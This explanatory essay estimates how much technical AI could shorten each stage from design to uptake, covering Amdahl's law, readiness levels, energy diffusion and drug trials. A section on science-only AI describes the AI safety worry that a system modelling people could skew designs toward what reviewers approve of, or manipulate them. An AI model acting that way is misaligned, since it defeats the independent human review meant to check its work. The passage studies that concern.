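# How long new technologies spend in design, testing, approval, scale-up and uptake, and how much of that time technical AI could save

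## The five stages and the arithmetic of speeding up one of them

A new technology usually takes years, and sometimes decades, to get from an idea to ordinary use. Someone has to design it, test it, get permission to sell it, learn to make it in quantity and then wait for people to adopt it. Some developers of artificial intelligence expect it to make science much faster. In February 2026 Kevin Weil, who heads AI for science at OpenAI, spoke of doing the next 25 years of science in five (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). Whether new technologies would reach patients, farmers or airline passengers that much faster depends on how much of the wait is spent on science.

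### From a sketch to ordinary use

A child's car seat goes through five stages. *Design* means finding and specifying what to make, including any discovery research that leads to a specific candidate. For the seat, it covers the shell, the foam and the harness. *Physical testing* means trials of the real thing in laboratories, animals, people, fields or flight. The car seat maker straps a dummy into a prototype and crashes it on a sled. *Approval* is the time a regulator, court, grid operator or other authority takes to decide whether people may use the thing. *Scale-up* is the move from one working example to reliable production in volume. For a car seat, this requires moulds, suppliers of webbing, and a production line that makes later seats as strong as the first. *Uptake* is the spread of an available product among the people and organisations that could use it. Parents mostly buy a car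 seat when they have a child of the right size, so even a much better seat spreads only as fast as families come to need one.

The whole span, from a stated starting point such as the first working prototype to a stated level of use, is the *time-to-impact*. (Engineers also grade maturity on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels, which ends at a system proven in operation and so leaves out most of uptake.)

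Products rarely pass through the stages one at a time and in order. A seat that fails its sled test goes back to design. If the moulded version flexes differently from the hand-built prototype, the maker has to test again. A confident firm orders its moulds before the certificate arrives and accepts the risk of scrapping them. Research projects also return to earlier stages. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a biomedical project into nine tasks and notes that a reviewer's comment near the end can send the team back to experimental design.

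The time and money needed for each loop of design and testing depend on the field. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution almost immediately and at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. This is one reason to be careful about extrapolating from AI's successes in mathematics. It also means that better design can help in two ways, by shortening the design stage and by reducing the number of repeat tests.

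### An AI that does only science

A *science-only AI* is a still-hypothetical system that is limited to science and engineering and does not model human minds or work by influencing people. General-purpose language models, by contrast, learn a good deal about people from the human writing they are trained on.

The idea comes from AI safety research. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) called for more work on advanced systems that do without models of people. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a city, and human planners review the result. Their approval is better evidence that the design is good if the AI knows only about transit. If it also knows a lot about what people approve of, its design may have drifted towards whatever looks good to planners. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this in terms of independent audits. They also worried that a system with an accurate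 model of people is already close to one that manipulates them.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) named the approach STEM AI. The proposal is to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use transparency tools, which let researchers inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure its reasoning is confined to those problems.

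A later proposal with a similar name restricts the system's goals instead of its subject matter. The "Scientist AI" described by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* has no goals of its own. It forms theories that explain its data, attaches probabilities to them, and can suggest informative experiments for humans to carry out. It may study any subject and may model people, including liars, as long as it does not imitate them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues do think that systems confined to one scientific domain might be enough for much research. Scientist AI is still in development. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument, but for one component, the step that separates facts from people's claims, it gives only requirements and no finished algorithm. In the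 same month, LawZero (2026), the Montreal organisation behind the project, announced a donation of computing from the chip company NVIDIA to help train the core parts.

Hubinger thought that confining an AI to technical problems could "massively limit" its usefulness, but that solving problems such as protein folding might still bring larger economic gains than any other kind of advanced AI. Kumar and Garrabrant asked how anyone would get to a better future even if such a system had solved atomically precise manufacturing. The value of a science-only AI depends largely on how long the later stages take. An AI might design a car seat in an afternoon, but a regulator would still have to approve it and parents would still have to buy it. If those steps are short, people could have most of the benefit of advanced AI from what may be a safer kind of system. Most of the wait remains if they are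 long, and people will still be tempted to build systems that persuade and negotiate.

The boundary is not perfectly clean. A transit system exists for people to use, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede, so even a statement of the problem includes some information about those people. For the car seat, the load on a child's neck is plainly an engineering matter, but how a tired parent threads the harness is closer to psychology, and someone would have to include it in the specification for a science-only AI.

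### Amdahl's law

This arithmetic comes from computing. Amdahl (1967) asked how much faster a computer could become if many processors shared the work. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on data-management housekeeping, which apparently had to be done in sequence. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it by two-thirds. This overhead alone would therefore limit the computer to five to seven times its original speed, however many processors handled the rest.

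Amdahl's paper has no equations. As Amdahl's law is now usually written, if a share p of a program's running time becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes 1/[(1 − p) + p/s] times faster. In the standard example, given in teaching material from Saylor Academy, 95% of a program can run in parallel. The program can never run more than 20 times faster, because the other 5% takes as long as before.

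For a product with several stages that follow one another, the same reasoning applies to each stage and the results add up:

New total = the sum over stages of t × [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here t is the length of a stage, p is the share of it that can go faster, and s is how many times faster that share goes. The example is a hypothetical product that needs ten years. In the middle column, AI makes design instantaneous. In the last column, half of testing and half of scale-up also go ten times faster. Testing, for instance, drops from 4 years to 4 × (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 2.2 years.

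| Stage | Years now | Instant design | Instant design, half of testing and scale-up ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical testing | 4 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale-up | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Uptake | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 5.75 |
| Speed-up | – | 1.25-fold | 1.74-fold |

Perfect design would cut the total from ten years to eight. Speeding up the other technical stages would save more, but the speed-up factor, s, soon stops mattering. Even if the fast halves of testing and scale-up took no time, the total would fall only from 5.75 years to 5.5. Once s is about ten, disagreements about p matter more than those about s.

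The fivefold gain Weil had in mind would require the invented product to finish in two years, and uptake alone takes that long. More generally, nothing gets five times faster unless at least 80% of its time can be compressed. This doesn't refute Weil's claim, which was about science and not products in use, but it does show how little we can infer about products in use from a speedup in science.

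The share p is hard to estimate because a stage contains both work and waiting. One study cited by Hebenstreit and colleagues put peer review at 17 weeks, while another found that reviewers spent about six hours on each review per round. An AI that reads a hundred times faster would save most of the six hours, but it would save the 17 weeks only if the waiting were eliminated too. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, makes the same point about data agreements between universities, hiring and visas, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, makes it about experiments, factories and safety certification. Both know these delays at first hand, and their essays are more useful for finding the slow steps than for measuring them. The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes the strength of bottlenecks in a formal model.

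### Floors and the critical path

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply essentially this formula to a three-year biomedical project, with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for cells to grow or a tumour to develop, and nothing shortens that wait. If the thinking and writing become 100 times faster and the other laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months instead of 36. The wait, originally a twelfth of the project, then takes up five-sixths of it. If only the thinking and writing speed up, the project takes about 12 months.

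Those factors are near the upper end of what the literature reports for particular tasks, and the eight senior researchers the team consulted were sceptical. Seven of them thought the factor for carrying out experiments was too high, and all seven who answered about designing experiments thought the same of that factor. The example also stops at publication, which for a medicine is far from the end of the process.

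The three months are a *floor*, the shortest time a step can take however clever its planner. A trial that follows patients for five years has a five-year floor. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, explains that these floors can add up because cells and animals run at their own speed and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. The essay concedes this even though the AI it describes is far broader than a science-only system and can direct people as well as equipment.

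Amodei has since speculated that trials of better-designed drugs might take one year. Teslo answered in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. Extracts from the essay, posted on the blog Marginal Revolution, mention the time needed to recruit a thousand patients across ten sites, and chronic diseases whose important outcomes appear only after years.

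Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get round some of these floors over time, for example through a new laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment. Each floor therefore applies only to a particular method, and anyone who claims that a step "cannot" go faster needs to state which method they assume.

Overlap also changes the sum. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical product carries out its year of scale-up during the last year of testing. The product now takes nine years, and halving the scale-up time saves nothing, because testing is still running when the factory is ready. The *critical path* is the chain of steps that sets the finishing date, here design, testing, approval and uptake. Speeding up a step outside it saves no time, but the path can change. If testing shrank to three months and approval to six, the year of scale-up would take longer than the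 two combined, so it would set the finishing date even if it began on the first day of testing. The formula above holds only for steps on the critical path, so one has to find the path again after every large improvement.

### Faster products and more products

*Time per product* is how long one product takes from start to finish. The *rate of products* is how many finish each year. Either can change without the other, and reports of AI speeding up research often confuse the two.

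Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. By hand, at half a day each, they would have taken most of a year, so the system was about 40 times faster. If it ran continuously in full batches of 16, it completed 43 batches at roughly four and a half hours each, so a single experiment took about as long as it takes a chemist. The system was faster because it ran many experiments at once and didn't stop at night.

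That is a real gain, and for some purposes the most important one. Amodei bases much of his case for fast progress in biology on it, arguing that most of the field's major discoveries do not depend on one another, so many more could be pursued at once. Suppose a firm now starts one ten-year product a year, and instant design would let it start ten. It would eventually finish ten a year, but the first of them would still take eight years.

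Even this assumes that the later stages can handle the extra work. If the number of designs grows but the number of crash-test sleds stays the same, prototypes have to queue and each product takes longer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI can already propose candidate drug molecules at scale, but experimental validation remains slow and costly, and scientists are unlikely to spend money testing an AI-generated hypothesis without some reason to expect a result.

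### Reading a published timeline

The choice of start and end dates can change a figure for how long a technology takes by half. A paper from OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical development of innovative drugs and 12 to 15 years for the full path from research to approval, neither of which includes uptake. An AI that took three years off the early research would cut the second number by 20 to 25% but leave the first unchanged.

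Counting only successful drugs is also misleading. According to the same paper, 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I, the first round of human trials, reach approval, or about one in thirteen. A timeline based on approved drugs leaves out the years spent on the other twelve. Patients with a disease that has no treatment wait through the failures too, sometimes one after another, so their wait can be far longer than the development time of the drug that finally works. Better design could shorten that wait a great deal by sending fewer drugs that would fail into trials, even if the average development time of a successful drug stayed the same.

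Finally, adding up stages that overlap counts the same months twice. Hebenstreit and colleagues collect figures of 17 weeks for peer review and between 91 and 639 days from submission to publication. These figures can't be added together, because peer review happens between submission and publication.

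## Technology readiness levels and the valley of death

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) grade a technology's maturity. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, with seven levels, in 1974, and the agency adopted a nine-level scale in the 1990s. Other agencies and many large manufacturers now use it too, which makes it the closest thing to a common measure for design and physical testing.

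### The nine levels

Suppose a team wants to measure methane from orbit with a laser. Its instrument would move up the scale in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* as follows.

| Level | The methane instrument | Evidence that completes the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic principles | Physicists report that methane absorbs a particular infrared wavelength | A peer-reviewed paper |
| 2. Concept | Someone proposes a satellite laser at that wavelength | A written case for feasibility and benefit |
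| 3. Proof of concept | A beam fades by the predicted amount as it crosses a tube of methane | Results that confirm predictions of the key parameters |
| 4. Components in the laboratory | Laser, detector and electronics work together as a rough assembly, or "breadboard" | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the conditions the instrument will face |
| 5. Components in a relevant environment | A better-built version works in a vacuum chamber, through heat and cold | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
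| 6. Prototype in a relevant environment | A realistic prototype, with the critical scaling problems solved, passes similar tests | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 7. Prototype in the operational environment | The prototype takes readings in space | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8. Flight qualified | The final instrument passes every test for its mission | Test results that verify predictions |
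| 9. Flight proven | The instrument maps methane on a real mission | Documented results from the mission |

From level 4 onwards, the team has to build something, measure it and show that the measurements agree with its predictions. A better designer might get the predictions right at the first attempt, but someone would still have to run the tests.

The levels are less clearly separated than the table suggests. NASA's heading for level 6 uses the word "operational" for the test environment, but the description beside it uses "relevant". This instrument could be tested in a relevant environment using a vacuum chamber, but it would have to be launched on a rocket to reach an operational one.

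### Years per level

Agencies and contractors rarely publish the dates on which a technology moved up a level. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, reprint one exception, a set of 19 aeronautical case histories from NASA's Langley Research Center. Twelve of the 19 have dates through level 9, and the median time for those to get there from level 1 was about 14 years. Times varied widely. The Surface Movement Advisor, an airport tool, took 3.4 years, while the tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then swings its rotors forward, took 47, including 22 between levels 5 and 6.

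Technologies that moved quickly through one early step tended to move quickly through the next (the correlation between the second and third steps is 0.9), but early speed had almost no relation to speed after level 6. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because the technology passes at that point from a research laboratory to people who must build a working system. The evidence is thin, since it covers only twelve technologies, all of which reached at least level 6. The dates also come from interviews, with some smoothing where people couldn't remember.

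In *It's All Rocket Science*, Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012) compared these figures with those for technologies that stabilise nuclear materials and concluded that the step times were very similar. The nuclear data used a different maturity scale, so they tried 33 ways of converting it and judged each by how well the result matched NASA's data. Some of the agreement therefore comes from how they chose the conversion.

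Other research has examined whether starting a project with immature technology makes it late. For *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked managers to rate the readiness of 23 technologies when each entered a product's design. The Army's Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition began with technologies at levels 2 and 3, and its costs grew by 88% and its schedule by 62%. The Comanche helicopter began with technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its costs grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. A Hughes satellite with solar cells at level 6 and a Jaguar car with controls at level 8 had no overruns.

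This contrast rests on only four products. GAO chose the commercial firms because they were successful, and it notes that changes in funding and scope also delayed the Comanche. The Jaguar's clean record also excludes the more than ten years Ford had spent developing the voice control before the car project adopted it. Waiting for mature technology keeps a project on schedule but doesn't necessarily get the product to users sooner.

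The statistics for spacecraft are shakier. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) modelled the link between low readiness and delay in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*. Published regressions of this kind appear to explain around 90% of the variation. When Conrow repeated the calculations with a standard correction for small samples, the share explained came out at 52% in one case and 2% in another, according to El-Khoury and Kenley. Conrow later re-examined the 28 NASA programmes behind the 2007 paper in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*.

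Mature components don't guarantee that a project will finish on time, either. GAO reported that of 11 major NASA projects that reported critical technologies in 2024, nine had brought them to level 6 by their preliminary design review. But GAO (2022) found that most projects met this standard and still had trouble maturing their designs, and that the portfolio as a whole faced unprecedented overruns and delays, made worse by the pandemic.

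### What the levels leave out

An instrument can reach level 9 after flying only once. The level does not measure whether a factory could make a thousand of them, what they would cost, or whether anyone would want them. Ford's night-vision system reached level 8, but the Jaguar team turned it down because it cost too much.

Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready* describes three aircraft technologies that reached level 6 but never got onto a new aircraft: riblets (fine grooves that reduce drag), coatings that insects don't stick to, and active flow control, which manipulates the air moving over a surface. Riblets still had to withstand wear, the coatings had to be practical in daily operation, and flow control had to satisfy the certifying authority, none of which had counted towards level 6.

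The steps are also unequal. The numbers give an order and nothing more, so letters would serve as well, and an average of several levels has no clear meaning. Conrow tried to repair this by asking experts to compare the maturity of every pair of levels, and fitted a curve to their answers:

Adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

On this curve, the step from level 1 to level 2 adds 0.08 to the score and the step from 8 to 9 adds 2.6. A technology at level 6 scores only 2.9 out of about 9. The curve doesn't measure years, and El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that experts can say what "2.5 times more mature" means. Still, it corrects the impression that a technology at level 6 is two-thirds of the way to maturity.

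### Between prototype and product

The *valley of death* is the gap between a working prototype and a product that ordinary investors or customers will pay for. Costs jump at this point because the next step may be a production line or a full-size plant, which tends to cost more than estimated. The risk has not fallen enough to make up for the higher cost. A solar panel that works in the laboratory may still fail after five years on a roof, and a lender has no record of earlier panels to judge it by. By then, the research funder has the demonstration it paid for and has moved on to other projects.

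GAO found that the Pentagon typically funded its research organisations only up to technology readiness level 5, while weapons programmes had far larger budgets. Managers who needed money for an immature technology therefore had good reason to move it into a weapons programme, where problems with the technology delayed the weapon.

In clean energy, the valley of death falls between government research and private capital. Engel-Cox, Merrill and colleagues, in *Clean energy technology pathways from research to commercialization*, explain that clean energy companies need so much time and money that most venture capital is a poor fit for them. In their example, thin-film solar panels made from cadmium telluride took nearly 30 years of research and development to become a commercial product. Researchers published a record laboratory efficiency of 15.8% in 1993. First Solar then helped develop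 a faster way to deposit the film and spent years proving in outdoor tests that its panels would last. The panels were ready for the market by 2003, and a first German contract followed in 2004, after independent studies had answered European worries about cadmium. First Solar also had some luck, since a shortage of refined silicon was holding back its competitors. Better science might have led to the faster deposition method sooner, but it is harder to see how it would have shortened the outdoor tests.

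Sometimes a project stalls because the technology or market it depends on isn't ready. Ford's voice control had to wait for fast processors, cheap memory and drivers who owned enough devices to want it.

The proportion of projects that fail in the valley of death is hard to estimate because most research starts from the survivors. Engel-Cox and colleagues note that many government-backed energy technologies never leave the laboratory or demonstration stage, but they studied four successes and give no failure rate. Seven of the 19 NASA histories stop at level 6, perhaps because the technologies had stalled or perhaps only because the interviews took place too early. The drug industry's figure of about one approval for every 13 candidates that enter human trials is unusually good evidence.

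*Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2014) cites research on 30 American product innovations that took about 30 years on average to get from invention to market, and another 14 before sales took off. The paper itself studies the *formative phase*, when a product is on sale but still crude, expensive and rare. It measures this phase from the first regular commercial production until 2.5% of potential users have adopted the product. Across 16 technologies, the phase lasted 22 years on average, with a median of 19.5. The stationary steam engine, at 85 years, raises the average somewhat.

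Bento and Wilson found no sign that formative phases have shortened over time. The Second World War helped shorten three of them: catalytic cracking in oil refineries (4 years), jet aircraft (7) and nuclear power (13). Military buyers cared little about price, and firms shared their intellectual property. These estimates are rough, as the car's formative phase lasts 23 years on the preferred definition and 82 on the most generous one.

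### Thirteen technologies from invention to widespread use

In the 2018 paper *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues followed 13 technologies over a longer span, which they split into two phases. The first runs from the first laboratory test of a prototype, anywhere in the world, until the product goes on sale or, for power generation, until the first commercial unit supplies the grid. The second ends when the number in use, or the installed capacity, first reaches 20% of its peak. Where a technology was still growing, they used the latest figure as the peak.

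| Technology and market | Invention | On the market | 20% of peak | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 23 + 46 = 69 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 26 + 18 = 44 |
| Cash machine, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 7 + 15 = 22 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 19 + 8 = 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 13 + 16 = 29 |
| LCD television, global | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
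| Lithium-ion battery, global | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 12 + 15 = 27 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 5 + 27 = 32 |
| LED light, UK | 1992 | 2002 | Not by 2016 | 10 + 14 = 24 so far |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 41 + 5 = 46 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 22 + 18 = 40 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 18 + 21 = 39 |
| Grid-connected solar, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 + 18 = 55 |

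The median total is 32 years, and the median for each phase is 18; medians of parts needn't add up to the median of the whole. Products that replaced something familiar took a median of 27 years, against 35.5 for new kinds of product. The four ways of generating electricity took 43 years, 24 to reach the market and 19 after that. Power stations last for decades, so owners replace them slowly, which may explain the longer time, but Gross and colleagues say they can't determine the reason from their data.

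The 24 years to market, out of 43 in total, include physical testing, approval and the building of the first factories as well as design. They also include years in which buyers had cheaper alternatives. Bell Laboratories made its silicon solar cell in 1954 and had a panel powering telephone lines in Georgia a year later. Solar power took another 36 years to reach the German grid commercially, and that time can't have been spent mainly on finding a design that worked.

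Regulation can also move the boundary between the phases. Europe restricted the burning of gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990, and the published medians count those 15 years as part of the gas turbine's time on the market. Using the dates in the table instead changes the medians for power generation to 29.5 years to reach the market and 18 years after that.

Some design work falls outside the first phase. Scientists established the photovoltaic effect in the 1870s, long before that phase began, and engineers keep improving products after launch.

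All 13 technologies found a market, and they were chosen partly because good data existed, so the median doesn't show how likely an invention is to succeed. One of them, the LED light, hadn't reached the mark in 2016, when it made up 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes. Without it, the median total would be 35.5 years.

The 20% mark can also bias the dates, because it is a share of each product's own peak. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, and the country passed a fifth of that number in 1954, when cars had been commonplace for decades. Much of the later growth came from a larger and richer population, so the mark dates the spread of cars too late. For a product that is still spreading, the measured date is too early, because its eventual peak will be higher than today's figure.

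### Can transitions be quick?

In 2016 the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool challenged the view that energy transitions must take many decades. His ten examples of fast transitions included French nuclear power, cleaner cooking stoves in China, bottled gas in Indonesia and Brazilian cars that run on either petrol or ethanol. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that Sovacool had measured the fast and slow cases differently.

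One criticism is that Sovacool measured only up to 25% of the market, while the historical studies measured up to 50%. Grubler and colleagues therefore double the quick times, which gives 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for older transitions in western Europe. Doubling is too much, because on the S-shaped logistic curve they use, going from 1% to 50% takes only about 1.3 times as long as going from 1% to 25%. So the quick cases would take roughly 4 to 21 years, which is still quick.

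The objection about stocks and flows is stronger. By 2009 about 90% of new cars sold in Brazil could run on either gasoline or ethanol, but a year later only 40% of registered cars could, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Catalytic converters show the same lag. Every new American car had one within a year of the rule requiring them, but they took ten years to reach 80% of the cars on the road.

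Grubler and colleagues also point out that most of the quick cases begin after others have been through the formative phase, so a country that adopts late gets a cheaper and more reliable product. French nuclear power is on Sovacool's list of quick cases, but it takes 39 years in the table above because the count there starts in 1941.

Sovacool's cases show that a proven product can spread fast when it works with existing infrastructure. Railways in the United States and the Soviet Union, two very different economies, replaced steam locomotives in 12 to 13 years. Upgrading the track took 26 to 27 years, and building the networks took about four or five decades. An invention that needs new infrastructure is more like the slower examples, even if it is well designed.

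Grubler and colleagues cite two classic studies, of 12 and 22 industrial innovations, in which adoption took between 2 years (tin cans in American breweries) and 52 years (electric humidity meters in British weaving) to rise from 10% to 90%. Upfront cost, expected profit and industry explained most of the variation. Engineers can change the first two, so a science-only AI could shorten some uptake by designing technologies that are cheaper to install or more profitable to run.

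## A new medicine

Most new medicines start with a *target*, usually a protein whose activity the drug should change. For osteoporosis, which thins the bones, the target might be a protein that slows bone growth. Researchers look for a compound that blocks the protein, adjust it until it works without doing much harm elsewhere, and test it in rats or other animals. If the results look good, the company asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, for permission to start human trials. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose. Phase 2 trials check for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials are meant to confirm this in a larger group. The FDA then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

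### From compound to approval

Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, estimated averages for each step across 13 areas of medicine.

| Stage | Average length (months) | Months until the next stage starts | Patients per trial | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31.2 | 31.2 | – | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 16.6 | 51 | 60% |
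| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 27.2 | 235 | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 630 | 66% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 | – | 88% |
| Total | 147.2 | 117.1 | – | 8.5% |

The lengths add up to 147 months, but a company may begin Phase 2 while Phase 1 is still running. Sertkaya and Berger correct for the overlap with ratios from an older study, in which Phase 1 lasted 33.1 months on average but Phase 2 started 19.8 months after Phase 1 began. The same ratio reduces the newer Phase 1 figure from 27.8 months to 27.8 × 19.8/33.1 = 16.6 months. With similar corrections for Phases 2 and 3, the whole path takes about 117 months, or a little under ten years.

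Eliminating the time spent on pre-trial work would therefore save at most 31.2 of 117 months, about 27%. Better design alone would save less, because those 31.2 months also include animal tests and getting the FDA's permission to start trials. The animal tests will remain unless simulation can replace them.

The 27% also depends on when the pre-trial stage is taken to begin. Sertkaya and Berger start it when chemists synthesise the compound, although they list target discovery as part of the stage. OpenAI's figures for the full path from research to approval leave roughly four to seven years before human trials, or 31 to 45% of the total. This larger share is more relevant for anyone who expects AI to help mainly by finding new targets.

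Newer data, however, show longer trials, which would lower the pre-trial share. The corrected averages imply 7.2 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, Smith, Hart and colleagues at IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells data about them, traced individual drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024, excluding those for Covid-19, and found a median of about 8 years. IQVIA (2026), using a different measure of clinical development, reports a median of 10 years for 2025. If the clinical stage takes 8 to 10 years, the pre-trial share drops to between 21 and 25%.

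Small changes in these figures may not mean much. IQVIA (2025) put the 2024 duration at 9.3 years, but a year later the company put it at 8.9 years.

The pre-trial stage matters more for cost than for time. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that it accounts for about 40% of the expected cost of a new drug, after allowing for failures and for the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. The share is this large because companies pay for many compounds that never reach the market. AI in design can therefore save a company a good deal of money even if patients get the drug only slightly sooner.

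### Where the time in a trial goes

Before treating anyone in a trial, the company has to write a protocol, sign contracts with hospitals and get approval from their ethics committees. It then recruits patients, treats and follows them, and cleans and analyses the data. There is often a gap before the next trial while managers study the results, decide whether to continue and find funding.

IQVIA thinks recruitment is the part companies could shorten most. Its median length rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by one of IQVIA's presidents. Cancer trials recruited faster that year, but the overall median rose because they still recruit more slowly than other trials and made up a larger share of the total. The gaps between trials added about 17 months to a drug's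 development in 2024, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025.

These numbers give a rough breakdown of the ten years. If each phase has one trial with the median recruitment time, recruitment takes about 49 months, gaps between phases about 20 and review about 16, which leaves about 35 months for set-up, follow-up and analysis. Each figure could be off by many months. The review time comes from a different dataset, and a Phase 1 trial with 51 participants probably recruits faster than the median. The gaps are also hard to reconcile with the overlapping phases in the health department's averages; presumably some companies overlap their phases while others wait. Even so, recruitment seems to take at least as long as follow-up.

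Software can already do some of this work. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development modelled an AI agent that monitors trials, and estimated that it would save about 10 weeks of the 117 months it takes to develop a cancer drug, or roughly 2% (Axios, *AI brings savings to clinical trials*, 2026). The start-up Formation Bio claims a much larger saving, up to half the time of a trial, from speeding up recruitment, regulatory filings and other administration (Perrigo, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials*, 2026). That figure is the company's own upper limit, and it doesn't include any shortening of the treatment period.

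A science-only AI also couldn't do all of the recruitment. It could search medical records for women with low bone density and no illness that would exclude them, but someone would still have to explain the trial to them and ask for their consent.

Companies can shorten the gaps without AI. Smith and colleagues report that Eli Lilly cut its average development time from about 10.5 years to between 8 and 8.5 by setting up a separate organisation for the purpose, and that this sometimes saved more than eight months in the transitions of a single programme. A company can close a gap by preparing or even starting Phase 3 before the Phase 2 results are complete, but it loses what it has spent on Phase 3 if the drug fails, and nearly two-thirds of drugs fail at Phase 2. Technical AI could shorten the gaps indirectly by reliably predicting Phase 2 results, which would make starting early more attractive.

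### How a better drug shortens its own trials

A trial has to separate the effect of a drug from the ordinary variation between patients. Statisticians express the effect as d, the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual patients vary. The number of patients needed in each group, or arm, is then roughly

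n = 16/d²

The 16 comes from two conventions. With n patients in each arm and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Researchers usually accept a result only if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want an 80% chance of passing that test if the drug works, which requires the true difference to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. Setting the true difference, dσ, equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7/d².

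Because d is squared, doubling the effect quarters the number of patients. A drug with an effect of 0.25 needs 256 patients per arm, or 512 in total. At 0.5 it needs 64 per arm, or 128 in total. If ten hospitals each recruit four patients a month, recruitment drops from about 13 months to just over three. If the trial also has to follow the last patient for a year, its total length falls from about 25 months to 15, a reduction of about 40%, although it needs 75% fewer patients.

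In the rough budget above, doubling a drug's effect would cut recruitment from 16 months to four in both Phase 2 and Phase 3, saving about two years in total. Making all the pre-trial work instant would save 31 months. An AI that designs better drugs might therefore save almost as much time by making them more effective as by designing them faster. The estimate is optimistic, because a company with a stronger drug might use fewer hospitals to save money rather than time. A stronger drug also wouldn't shorten Phase 1, because the size of those trials doesn't depend on how well the drug works.

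Safety testing also requires large trials, however effective the drug is. A trial must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Good existing treatments make trials larger too. If a new osteoporosis drug has to beat an old one instead of a placebo, d is the difference between the two drugs, which may be small even if both work well.

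A trial that measures fractures needs a slightly different formula, because the evidence comes from the patients who break a bone. If h is the risk of a fracture on the drug divided by the risk without it, a trial with two equal arms needs about 31/(ln h)² fractures in total. That is about 250 fractures for a drug that cuts the risk by 30%, and 37 for one that cuts it by 60%. A much better drug can therefore also shorten the wait for enough fractures, but a six-month trial cannot show that its protection will last for five years.

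### Could trials take one year?

In a February 2026 interview, while arguing with Amodei about how much computing power an AI company should buy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to suppose that clinical trials would take a year. Teslo's essay on clinical trials attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, but he had said that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Later in the interview, Amodei worried that the approval process would back up as AI produced more drugs. He argued that the current system developed around drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects, and that it might be unnecessarily burdensome for drugs with obvious benefits.

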